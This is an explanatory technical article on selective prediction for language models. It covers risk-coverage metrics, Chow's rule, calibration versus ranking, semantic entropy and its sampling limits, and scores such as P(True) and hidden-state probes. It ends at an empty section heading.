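# Selective prediction and confidence-based deferral in language models with open-ended outputs

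## How a model decides whether to answer or to defer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. It abstains when it withholds an answer, and defers when it also passes the case to someone else, usually a person. For example, a clinic might have a model assign billing codes to discharge letters, accept the codes for which the model's confidence is high, and send the other letters to a clerk. The clinic automates less of the work but expects fewer wrong codes.

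The idea of deferring when unsure is much older than language models. The engineer C. K. Chow worked on it in 1957 for machines that read characters, and most of the terms below apply to those machines too.

### Predictor, score and threshold

A predictor $f$ returns an answer $f(x)$ for an input $x$, and a confidence score $s(x)$ should be high when that answer is right. The operator picks a threshold $\tau$. The system returns $f(x)$ if $s(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. The score can come from the predictor or a separate model, and it need not be a probability.

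Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases. With $y$ for the right answer,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\Pr[s(x)\ge\tau],\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\Pr[f(x)\ne y \mid s(x)\ge\tau].$$

The modern formulation comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They treat the system as a classifier paired with a selection function, and study which combinations of risk and coverage any learning method can reach. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of cases on which a learner that must never err has to reject everything, even though the data contain no noise.

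### Ten answers in order of confidence

Suppose a model has answered ten questions, and someone has sorted the answers from most to least confident and marked them. The wrong ones turn out to sit at ranks 4, 7, 9 and 10. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time gives this:

| Rank | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0% |
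| 4 | wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. Risk can fall as coverage grows. Here, an operator who accepts an error rate of up to 20% should answer six questions rather than five, because the sixth answer is correct and lowers the error rate from one in five to one in six.

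At 50% coverage, the model has answered five of ten questions and got one wrong, so selective risk is 20%. The chance that an incoming question gets a wrong answer from the model is only 10%, because the model doesn't answer half of them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that one family of statistical guarantees for abstention covers only this second probability. A person reading a released answer cares about the selective risk.

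To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, where lower is better. For $N$ answers in order of confidence it is the plain average of the selective risks, as in the formula that Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use (they go on to train a model on it):

$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_i,\qquad R_i=\frac{\text{errors among the } i \text{ most confident answers}}{i}.$$

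The ten risks in the table add up to about 1.886, so AURC, their average, is about 0.189. A score that ordered the answers at random would have an expected risk of 40%, the overall error rate, at every coverage level. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this flat line as its baseline. The best possible order puts all four errors last and gives an AURC of 0.113. The score in the table closes most of the gap between random and the best possible order. An AURC below 0.113 would require the model to get more questions right.

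AURC penalizes confident errors heavily because each one counts in the average at its own rank and again at every rank below it. Swapping the wrong answer at rank 4 with the right answer at rank 1 would almost double AURC, from 0.189 to 0.372. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this excessive and propose averaging wrong answers released as a share of all cases. The same swap raises that measure only from 0.14 to 0.17. In a comparison of thirteen confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to their measure changed the ranking of the scores on five datasets. However, AURC is still the usual measure.

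### Chow's rule

The curve lays out the bargains on offer. Choosing among them takes prices. Let a wrong answer cost 10, a handover cost 1 and a right answer cost nothing; the handover price has to include the reviewer's own errors as well as the reviewer's time. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it out costs $10(1-p)$ on average. Deferring costs 1. Answering is the cheaper course when

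$$10(1-p)\le 1,\quad\text{that is, when } p\ge 0.9.$$

This is Chow's rule, which Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed in general form. For costs $W_e$ of an error, $W_r$ of a rejection and $W_c$ of a correct answer, the system should accept its most probable answer only if that probability is at least $1-t$, where

$$t=\frac{W_r-W_c}{W_e-W_c}.$$

With the prices above, $t=0.1$. Rejected characters in Chow's setting went to a rescan or to manual inspection.

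With $t=0.1$, every accepted answer has at least a 90% chance of being right, so selective risk cannot exceed 10% and will usually be lower. Chow showed that $t$ is also the rate at which additional deferrals prevent errors. Of the ten deferred cases closest to the threshold, about one would have been an error and nine would have been right. This threshold is correct if an error is ten times as bad as a deferral, though it may look too strict to someone watching the review queue. Each further cut in the error rate takes more deferrals than the one before, because the most doubtful cases are deferred first.

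In hindsight, answering all ten questions would give a total penalty of 40, deferring all ten would give 10, and answering only the top three would give 7, the lowest total for any cutoff. Extending the cutoff to rank 6 would avoid three deferrals but let in one error, raising the total to 14.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose an instruction that amounts to Chow's rule. The test question tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold $t$ (here $t$ is the threshold itself, whereas Chow's $t$ was its distance from certainty). A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 9 points at a threshold of 0.9. Subtracting one point from every outcome gives scores of 0, −1 and −10, which match the penalties used above. Most tests deduct nothing for a mistake, so the best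 policy is to guess every time.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes that a system can apply the rule without knowing $p$ exactly, as long as it knows which side of the cut-off $p$ lies on. With a cut-off of 0.8, for example, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But the derivation assumes that the probabilities a model assigns match how often its answers are right, so it does not hold if the model assigns 0.9 to answers that are right 60% of the time.

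### Calibration is not ranking

A score is perfectly calibrated if, among all answers with confidence 0.7, 70% are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure of the shortfall is expected calibration error, ECE. An evaluator groups the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

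$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b-\text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|.$$

AUROC measures a different property, ranking, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Six of the ten answers are right and four are wrong, which gives 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83.

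A model can be well calibrated without ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and it can rank them well while being poorly calibrated. If a model answers six of ten questions correctly and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6, its calibration is perfect and its ECE is zero. But its AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold releases either all ten answers or none. If the model instead gives 0.99 to each of the six right answers and 0.95 to each of the four wrong ones, all ten fall in the top bin, with an average confidence of 0.974 and an accuracy of 60%. Its ECE is then 0.374, which is very poor, but its AUROC is 1, and a threshold of 0.97 releases every right answer and no wrong one.

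The second model is better for selective prediction, and Luo and colleagues conclude more generally that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for this task. But an operator who takes the second model's confidence scores at face value and sets the threshold at 0.9, following Chow's rule, will accept all four errors. Good ranking makes a good threshold possible, but finding that threshold requires either calibrated scores or a set of cases with known answers.

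The distinction matters in practice because the standard methods for improving calibration mostly leave the ranking unchanged. They rescale the raw score by passing it through a curve. If the curve always rises, the answers stay in the same order, and at any given coverage the system answers the same cases as before. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, prove this and then test a related method, temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one constant before turning them into probabilities and can reorder cases slightly. On a standard image dataset with three network designs, temperature scaling improved ECE every time but left the distance from the ideal risk-coverage curve largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder cases, reduced that distance the most.

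Those were image classifiers, but results for language models are similar. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) recalibrated seven models separately for each of several African languages. ECE fell, but the share of questions the models could answer in those languages without exceeding their English error rate did not change. A score can even have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, as in the 0.6 example, which is why *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) recommends that practitioners report AUROC or a risk-coverage curve alongside ECE.

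A model can attempt about the right share of problems and still misjudge which ones it can solve. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose, before attempting a mathematics problem, between solving it and delegating it to a stronger system. One model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were correct. If it had tried every problem, 81.8% of its choices would have been correct.

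AUROC ignores how often the model is right, so a model that gets one question in twenty right can still have an AUROC of 1. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two equally accurate models, if one is better at every point on one of the two kinds of curve, it is also better at every point on the other. When the models' curves cross, the areas under the two kinds of curve can rank the models differently.

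### One choice or a long series of them

We have assumed so far that the predictor picks an answer and gives a confidence score with it. How well this assumption holds for a language model depends on the form of the answer.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and whatever it has already written; the software around it selects one, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text $y_1,\dots,y_n$ in reply to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of step probabilities:

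$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

When a question has a fixed list of permitted answers, such as options labelled A to D, a single step is enough to get a confidence score. The model's probabilities for the four letters are its probabilities for the four answers, so if B has 0.85 after the four are rescaled to add up to one, 0.85 can serve as the confidence score. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) take their score from the probability of the selected option in this way in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. Whether such scores are calibrated, or rank correct answers above incorrect ones, has to be measured.

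When a model composes free-form text instead of choosing from a list of permitted answers, it doesn't produce a single probability for its answer. Multiplying the token probabilities gives only the probability of that exact string, and the same answer worded differently has its own probability. The product also shrinks with length. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has a total probability of about 0.36, and a longer reply that is just as sound would have a lower one. Reading a single reply doesn't show how confident the model is either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew, and three attempts produced three different wrong dates, each of which looked like any other date.

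Even the error count in the table is harder to obtain when answers are open-ended. A multiple-choice answer can be checked against a key, but marking a paragraph takes judgement. Several different paragraphs may deserve full marks, and any marking mistake affects every measure defined above. It is therefore unclear how well a language model that writes its own answers can still separate those to release from those to hand to a person, and how much of the lost ability it would regain by choosing from a list of options.

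## How probability is spread over possible answers

The probability a model assigns to an open-ended reply is a poor confidence score, because it depends on length and exact wording as well as content. The best-known remedy, semantic entropy, samples several replies to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning.

### Length

If a reply's score is the product of its token probabilities and each token has a probability of 0.95, a twenty-token reply scores 0.36 and a forty-token reply scores 0.13. A system with a threshold of 0.3 would release the short reply and defer the long one, even though the per-token probability is the same in both.

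The usual fix is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities over the reply. Exponentiating this average gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and both replies now score 0.95. (Papers often report its inverse, perplexity.) Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this fix in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* but concede that it has "little theoretical justification". Averaging this way amounts to assuming that long and short replies are equally uncertain on average.

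Averaging can also hide doubt about a single word. Suppose a model writes a twenty-token sentence that contains a year, with a probability of 0.2 for the year and 0.99 for each of the other nineteen tokens. The geometric mean is 0.91. If the model had written only the year, the score would have been 0.2. The model is equally unsure of the year in both cases, but the other tokens raise the sentence's average.

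This may partly explain why averaging tends to reverse the length effect instead of removing it. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) plotted uncertainty against length for replies by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in translation, summarisation and school mathematics. Longer replies looked more uncertain when measured by the raw product, but less uncertain when measured by perplexity. In translation both trends are artefacts, because translation quality hardly changed with length. To correct for length, the paper proposes fitting a straight line to the plotted scores and subtracting it.

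In other tasks, the length of a reply helps predict whether it is correct. Harder mathematics problems tend to need longer solutions, and accuracy fell with length in the same study, so the raw product's penalty on long replies is appropriate there. *TokUR* (2025) found that averaging over length lowered the AUROC of the model's log-probability on three sets of mathematics problems. It also found that length alone was a competitive confidence score when shorter solutions were treated as more confident. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues add back the part of the length trend that reflects quality, which requires a set of replies already graded for quality.

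The grading method can also distort these comparisons. ROUGE-L, a common automatic metric, measures word overlap with a reference answer and favours short replies, so any confidence score that tracks length will look good against it. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025), length alone was a competitive confidence score when answers were graded by word overlap, but came last when a language model graded them.

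### Surface form competition

Even if length had no effect, the same answer could come in many wordings, and each wording takes a share of the probability. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model divides its probability among five replies:

| Reply | Probability | Meaning class |
|---|---|---|
| "Sydney" | 0.35 | Sydney |
| "Canberra" | 0.30 | Canberra |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.15 | Canberra |
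| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.10 | Canberra |
| "Melbourne" | 0.10 | Melbourne |

The most probable string is "Sydney", which is wrong, but three of the replies mean Canberra and have a combined probability of 0.55. A meaning class is the set of all wordings that give the same answer to a question. Canberra is the most probable class here, and its total probability is the model's semantic confidence. The Canberra class would pass a threshold of 0.5, although no single string would.

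*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this splitting its name. It studies multiple-choice tests in which the model sees only the question and the evaluator then looks up the probability of each option as a string. One question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which is not an option, and give "whirlpool bath" less than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 picks "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but picks "Canada" when "USA" is rewritten as "U.S. of A."

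Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the correction had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 86.7% of the datasets, depending on the model size.

To test whether competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a dataset of causes and effects so that the model scored the same sentence after each option, which removed the competition. If competition had been hurting performance, plain probability should have done better on the reversed questions, but it did so at only four of the eight model sizes. The reversed sentences were also less natural, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing competition.

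Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, supplied a formula for the size of the effect. For a set of options $L$, let $G_\ell$ be the meaning class of option $\ell$. Surface form competition is the probability that belongs to these classes but falls on wordings outside the list:

$$\text{SFC}=\sum_{\ell\in L}\bigl(P(G_\ell\mid x)-P(\ell\mid x)\bigr).$$

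Nobody can list every wording in a class, so this quantity is hard to measure directly. But it cannot exceed the probability that the model puts on strings outside the list. This gives a simple test. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two most probable options, competition cannot change which option wins when

$$1-\sum_{\ell\in L}P(\ell\mid x)\;<\;P(\ell_1\mid x)-P(\ell_2\mid x).$$

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of it went to synonyms of "puddle", that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose. If the options in the Australian example are the bare strings "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", 0.25 is left over and Sydney leads by only 0.05, so the leftover probability could change the winner. All of it belongs to Canberra, and counting it puts Canberra first.

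The test guarantees which answer is chosen, but not its confidence score. "Whirlpool bath" is certain to win, but its class could have any probability from 0.55 to 0.65, so it may or may not meet a threshold of 0.6.

Moving a model's stray probability onto the answer options does not always make it more accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with six models, including several versions of GPT-3, on three multiple-choice tests. When the prompt listed the options with letters and included one worked example, the models put nearly 100% of their probability on the options. FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training to follow instructions, needed to see the options to do well. Two models without that training, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the probability on the options was lowest.

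Part of the explanation is that the list of options shows a model which strings are allowed, while the question helps it choose among them. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, showing the models the options without the question raised the probability on the options from about zero to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that probability by only about 3 percentage points, but raised accuracy by about 12. A model can put all its probability on the allowed strings without being able to identify the right one.

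### Semantic entropy

With free-form output there is no list, and the operator cannot write down every wording of every answer. But an operator can sample. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and the paper by Farquhar and colleagues in *Nature* the next year brought it into wide use. The method has four steps:

1. Sample several replies to the same question, choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Ten replies is the usual number.
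2. Group the replies by meaning. A second language model judges whether one reply entails another, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is. Two replies share a class if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do.
3. Add up the probabilities of the replies in each class, and rescale the totals so that they sum to one. Where the model's provider does not reveal probabilities, use the share of samples in each class instead. This variant is called discrete semantic entropy.
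4. Compute the entropy of the classes:

$$\text{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x).$$

Entropy is zero if one class has all the probability, and $\ln k$ if $k$ classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. In the Australian example, entropy is about 1.47 nats over the five strings and 0.93 nats over the three meanings. The difference comes from uncertainty about wording, which is not a reason to defer.

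Entailment in both directions is a strict test of whether two answers mean the same thing. A model in the *Nature* study was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes replied "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The replies went into separate classes because the year alone does not entail the full date, and this made the model look uncertain. Whether the replies should be separated depends on whether the person asking needs the day.

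Semantic entropy also describes the question, so it is the same whichever answer the system releases. In the Australian example, it is 0.93 for both "Canberra" and "Melbourne", although Melbourne has a probability of only 0.10. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, point out that a language model can easily have low overall uncertainty but low confidence in the reply it gives, because systems often release a reply drawn at random.

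Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic, and on real search queries. They used six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each question, they graded one reply generated with almost no randomness and computed entropy from ten replies sampled with more randomness. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, reached 0.698. The discrete variant of semantic entropy did about as well as the full method.

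The questions suited the method to some extent, because Farquhar and colleagues withheld the reading passages that come with some of the datasets. When the models had the passages, they made too few errors of the kind the researchers wanted to study.

Longer texts need an extra step, since two paragraphs rarely mean exactly the same thing. The researchers split 21 short biographies by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sampled three new answers to each question and computed entropy over those answers and the original claim. This ranked true claims above false ones better than P(True) did, though accuracy was slightly higher with P(True) once the system had rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims.

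### What a few samples miss

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how a model divides its probability among answers. In the Australian example, about 35% of batches of ten don't include "Melbourne". One such batch, with six replies of "Canberra" and four of "Sydney", gives an entropy of 0.67 nats, well below the true value of 0.93.

Such estimates are too low on average. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the main term of the error for a large sample of size $n$ from $r$ classes as $(r-1)/2n$, which is 0.1 nats for three meanings and ten replies. The error grows with the number of possible meanings, so estimates are furthest below the true value for the questions with the most spread. This can change the ranking of questions, whereas an equal error on every question would not.

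McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared entropy estimates from ten samples with entropy from 100 samples, which stood in for the true value, for five models. The ten-sample estimates were too low on average. For most of the models, the error was largest on a set of biomedical questions with up to fifteen accepted answers each. Correcting for meanings missing from the sample cut the mean squared error on those questions by more than half for every model.

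The correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet caught. Its classic form estimates the total probability of all unseen classes as the share of samples whose class appeared exactly once. If ten replies divide into five for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne, the estimate is 10%. McCabe and Huang (2026) refine the idea in *SENECA*, but also note that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general.

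When all ten replies agree, no class has appeared exactly once, so the classic correction leaves the entropy estimate at zero. But a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 will produce ten identical answers by chance 35% of the time. Drawing more samples helps, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes sampling each question until its estimate is precise enough.

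The exact entropy may matter less than these refinements suggest. McCabe and colleagues also scored answers using only an estimate of how many different meanings the model could produce. Two such estimates identified wrong answers better than all but one of the other methods that use only sampled text.

Semantic confidence has the opposite problem, because a small sample tends to make it too high. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers. In ten samples, the more frequent answer will appear 6.2 times on average, since the samples usually split unevenly by chance. An operator who uses that answer's share of the samples as the model's confidence will report 62% on average when the true figure is 50%.

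*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using one set of samples to select the answer and another to measure how often the model gives it. In the evenly split case, the second set gives a confidence of 50% on average. The measured confidence can be lower than the probability of the model's most likely answer. In the Australian example, if the first set happens to favour Sydney, the second will put the confidence near 0.35, not 0.55. That is the right number for selective prediction, because Sydney is the answer the system would release.

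Wang and colleagues compared the two procedures on five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three sets of open-ended questions, with 50 samples per question. Using separate sets of samples gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations of model and question set, but by at most 0.02, while the ECEs ranged from 0.17 to 0.69. On questions where two answers are close, the bias shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so it would be roughly twice as large with the usual ten. Even so, most of the gap between confidence and accuracy must have another cause.

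### Several right answers

A model can spread its probability widely even when all its answers are correct. Suppose someone asks for a prime number below 10, and the model replies 2, 3, 5 or 7 with equal probability. All four replies are correct, but they have different meanings, so semantic confidence is only 0.25 and semantic entropy is $\ln 4$, about 1.39 nats, which is higher than in the Australian example. A system that deferred every question with semantic entropy above 1 nat would send the prime-number question to a person and answer the one about Australia, where the model's best answer has a probability of 0.55.

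When a question has several right answers, as "Name a prime number" does, a model may spread probability across them without being wrong. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't remove this spread, because 3 and 7 are different answers, and drawing more samples only confirms it. Sometimes the operator can change the question. "What is the smallest prime number?" has one right answer, so a spread of replies would be a sign of error.

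*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that when a question had several valid answers, correct replies received higher uncertainty on every score tested and became harder to tell from wrong ones. Ambiguous questions can have the reverse effect. If a question has two readings and the model always assumes the same one, its replies agree and its uncertainty looks low, even though the user may have meant the other.

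### Consistent wrong answers

If a model replies "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, all the samples fall into one class, so semantic confidence is 1 and semantic entropy is 0. A model that replies "Canberra" every time gets the same scores, so no threshold can separate the wrong answer from the right one. *Semantic Energy* (2025) argues that entropy would represent a model's uncertainty accurately only if training had covered every possible response and the model had fitted the training data without bias.

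Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes names KRAS G12D. The method was not designed for errors that a model makes consistently, such as a common misconception learned from training data. Because semantic entropy did better than methods that can also detect other kinds of error, Farquhar and colleagues inferred that confabulations were a principal source of wrong answers at the time.

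Repeated sampling may reveal a smaller share of errors as models grow. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's default reply is wrong and fifteen random samples all have the same meaning as that reply. They counted such errors in nine models of up to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, and sometimes slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which sampling cannot reveal, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

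Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on four models. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 when the wrong answers were all inconsistent, and 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all self-consistent. The low scores were almost inevitable, because the researchers had selected errors with no spread. The results for P(True) are more informative, because it does not depend on spread in the same way. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.67–0.85 on inconsistent errors to 0.53–0.75 on self-consistent ones.

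The frequency of these errors depends heavily on the questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the wrong answers by a small Llama model on a general-knowledge test were identical in all ten samples. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. On average, wrong answers there were slightly more varied than right ones, but not by enough to be useful.

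*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.51, no better than chance, for models trained to follow instructions. The models in the *Nature* study had similar training and reached 0.790, so training cannot be the whole explanation. The questions may account for some of the difference, since the confident errors in the newer study were concentrated on little-known subjects. In 68.4% of those errors, the model produced the same invented name or other entity in all ten samples.

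Sampling temperature also affects the count. At a lower temperature, a model chooses its most probable tokens more often, so its replies vary less. *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of the self-consistent errors they found might have been less consistent at 1. However, raising the temperature will add little variation when a single wrong answer has nearly all the probability.

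Newer models can still give the same wrong answer in most of their samples. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's most frequent answer made up 83.5% of its samples on average but was right only 48.2% of the time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that models' errors become more consistent when they reason step by step before answering. It also cites an audit in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed.

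A model can also repeat a wrong answer when the question is reworded. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 judged each case in three versions with the same meaning. They made 2,014 errors in 23,170 judgements, and 60% of the errors were in cases where their verdicts were highly consistent. Sending only the inconsistent cases to a human reviewer would therefore have missed most of the errors.

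A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got a difficult multiple-choice question wrong, they sometimes chose the same wrong option, and each model's own samples mostly agreed on it. Only 46 questions were in common, but on some of them all four models tested gave the same answer, which differed from the answer key. The key may be wrong on some of those questions.

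## Confidence scores for a free-form answer

Semantic entropy requires about ten extra replies to each question and a second model to group them by meaning. An operator can also score an answer by the probabilities of its tokens, by how often other samples agree with it, by asking the model whether the answer is correct, or by training a small classifier on the model's internal activations. These scores differ in how much computation and access to the model they require, and they fail on different answers.

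### Token probabilities and agreement

Sequence likelihood, the product or geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, is the score that takes the least extra computation. The model already computes these probabilities as it generates the answer, so the operator only needs a provider that returns them.

The operator can compute an agreement score from the model's text alone, by sampling more replies to the same question and taking the share that mean the same as the answer. If 11 of 20 replies to the question about Australia's capital mean Canberra and 2 mean Melbourne, "Canberra" scores 0.55 and "Melbourne" 0.10. But twenty samples take about twenty times as much compute as the answer, and another model usually has to compare their meanings. Fewer samples give a coarser score. With three, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

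### P(True) and stated confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced P(True), which reduces scoring an open-ended answer to a choice between two options. The model first answers the question. It then receives a second prompt containing the question and its answer, and has to choose whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is the probability of (A). Because this choice takes only one token, the length and wording of the answer no longer enter the calculation directly. The method adds one short model call.

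The researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, story completion, mathematics problems and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether an answer was true or false also helped, though less for programs and written-out mathematics than for short answers.

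A model's own answers are especially hard for it to judge. It generates answers that it considers probable, so its errors tend to be ones it also rates as plausible. Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers were easier to classify as right or wrong, regardless of the size of the model judging them.

A weak model may be unable to judge its own answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports a benchmark on which Llama-3.2-1B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48 and its stated confidence 0.47, both no better than chance. But AURC was about 0.97 for both, so the model got almost every question wrong, and there were few right answers to rank above the wrong ones.

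Stated confidence is a number the model writes when prompted, either with the answer or in a later call. It takes only a few tokens and works with any chat service. However, the model generates the number as ordinary text, so it need not match the probabilities the model computes.

### Probes

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that takes the hidden states of an answer and predicts whether the answer is right. To train one, the operator needs the model's weights and a set of answers marked right or wrong. Once the probe is trained, scoring an answer takes almost no extra compute.

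Kadavath and colleagues trained a related predictor called P(IK), for "I know", which estimates the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, before the model has written anything. They sampled 30 answers per question, used the share that were right as the target, and retrained the whole model along with the predictor. A version trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on story completion. Adding story completion and two other tasks to the training data raised the AUROC on story completion to 0.853.

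Probes have the same weakness. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 of them and tested each on data more or less similar to its training data. Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 1 for the best possible order of the answers and 0 for a random order. These are the results for one of the best designs, a probe on the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with sequence likelihood for comparison:

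| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, with the same task and different ones | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Several datasets, all with a different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence likelihood) | 0.57 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the probe outperformed sequence likelihood only when it was trained and tested on the same dataset. On long answers, sequence likelihood was useless, and the probe was very useful only on the dataset it was trained on. When a language model did the grading instead of an automatic consistency metric, the probe did somewhat better on unfamiliar datasets, scoring at most 0.55 on short answers and 0.14 on long ones.

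A probe trained on a new dataset can still find information about correctness in the hidden states, but the pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones changes between datasets. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same domain, but not consistently when moved to another domain, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

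A more flexible classifier can perform better on data similar to its training data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that small neural networks beat every linear probe on trivia questions in three models. But in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a probe applied to a model's step-by-step reasoning detected failures caused by gaps in the model's ability less often than near misses.

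### The scores on the same questions

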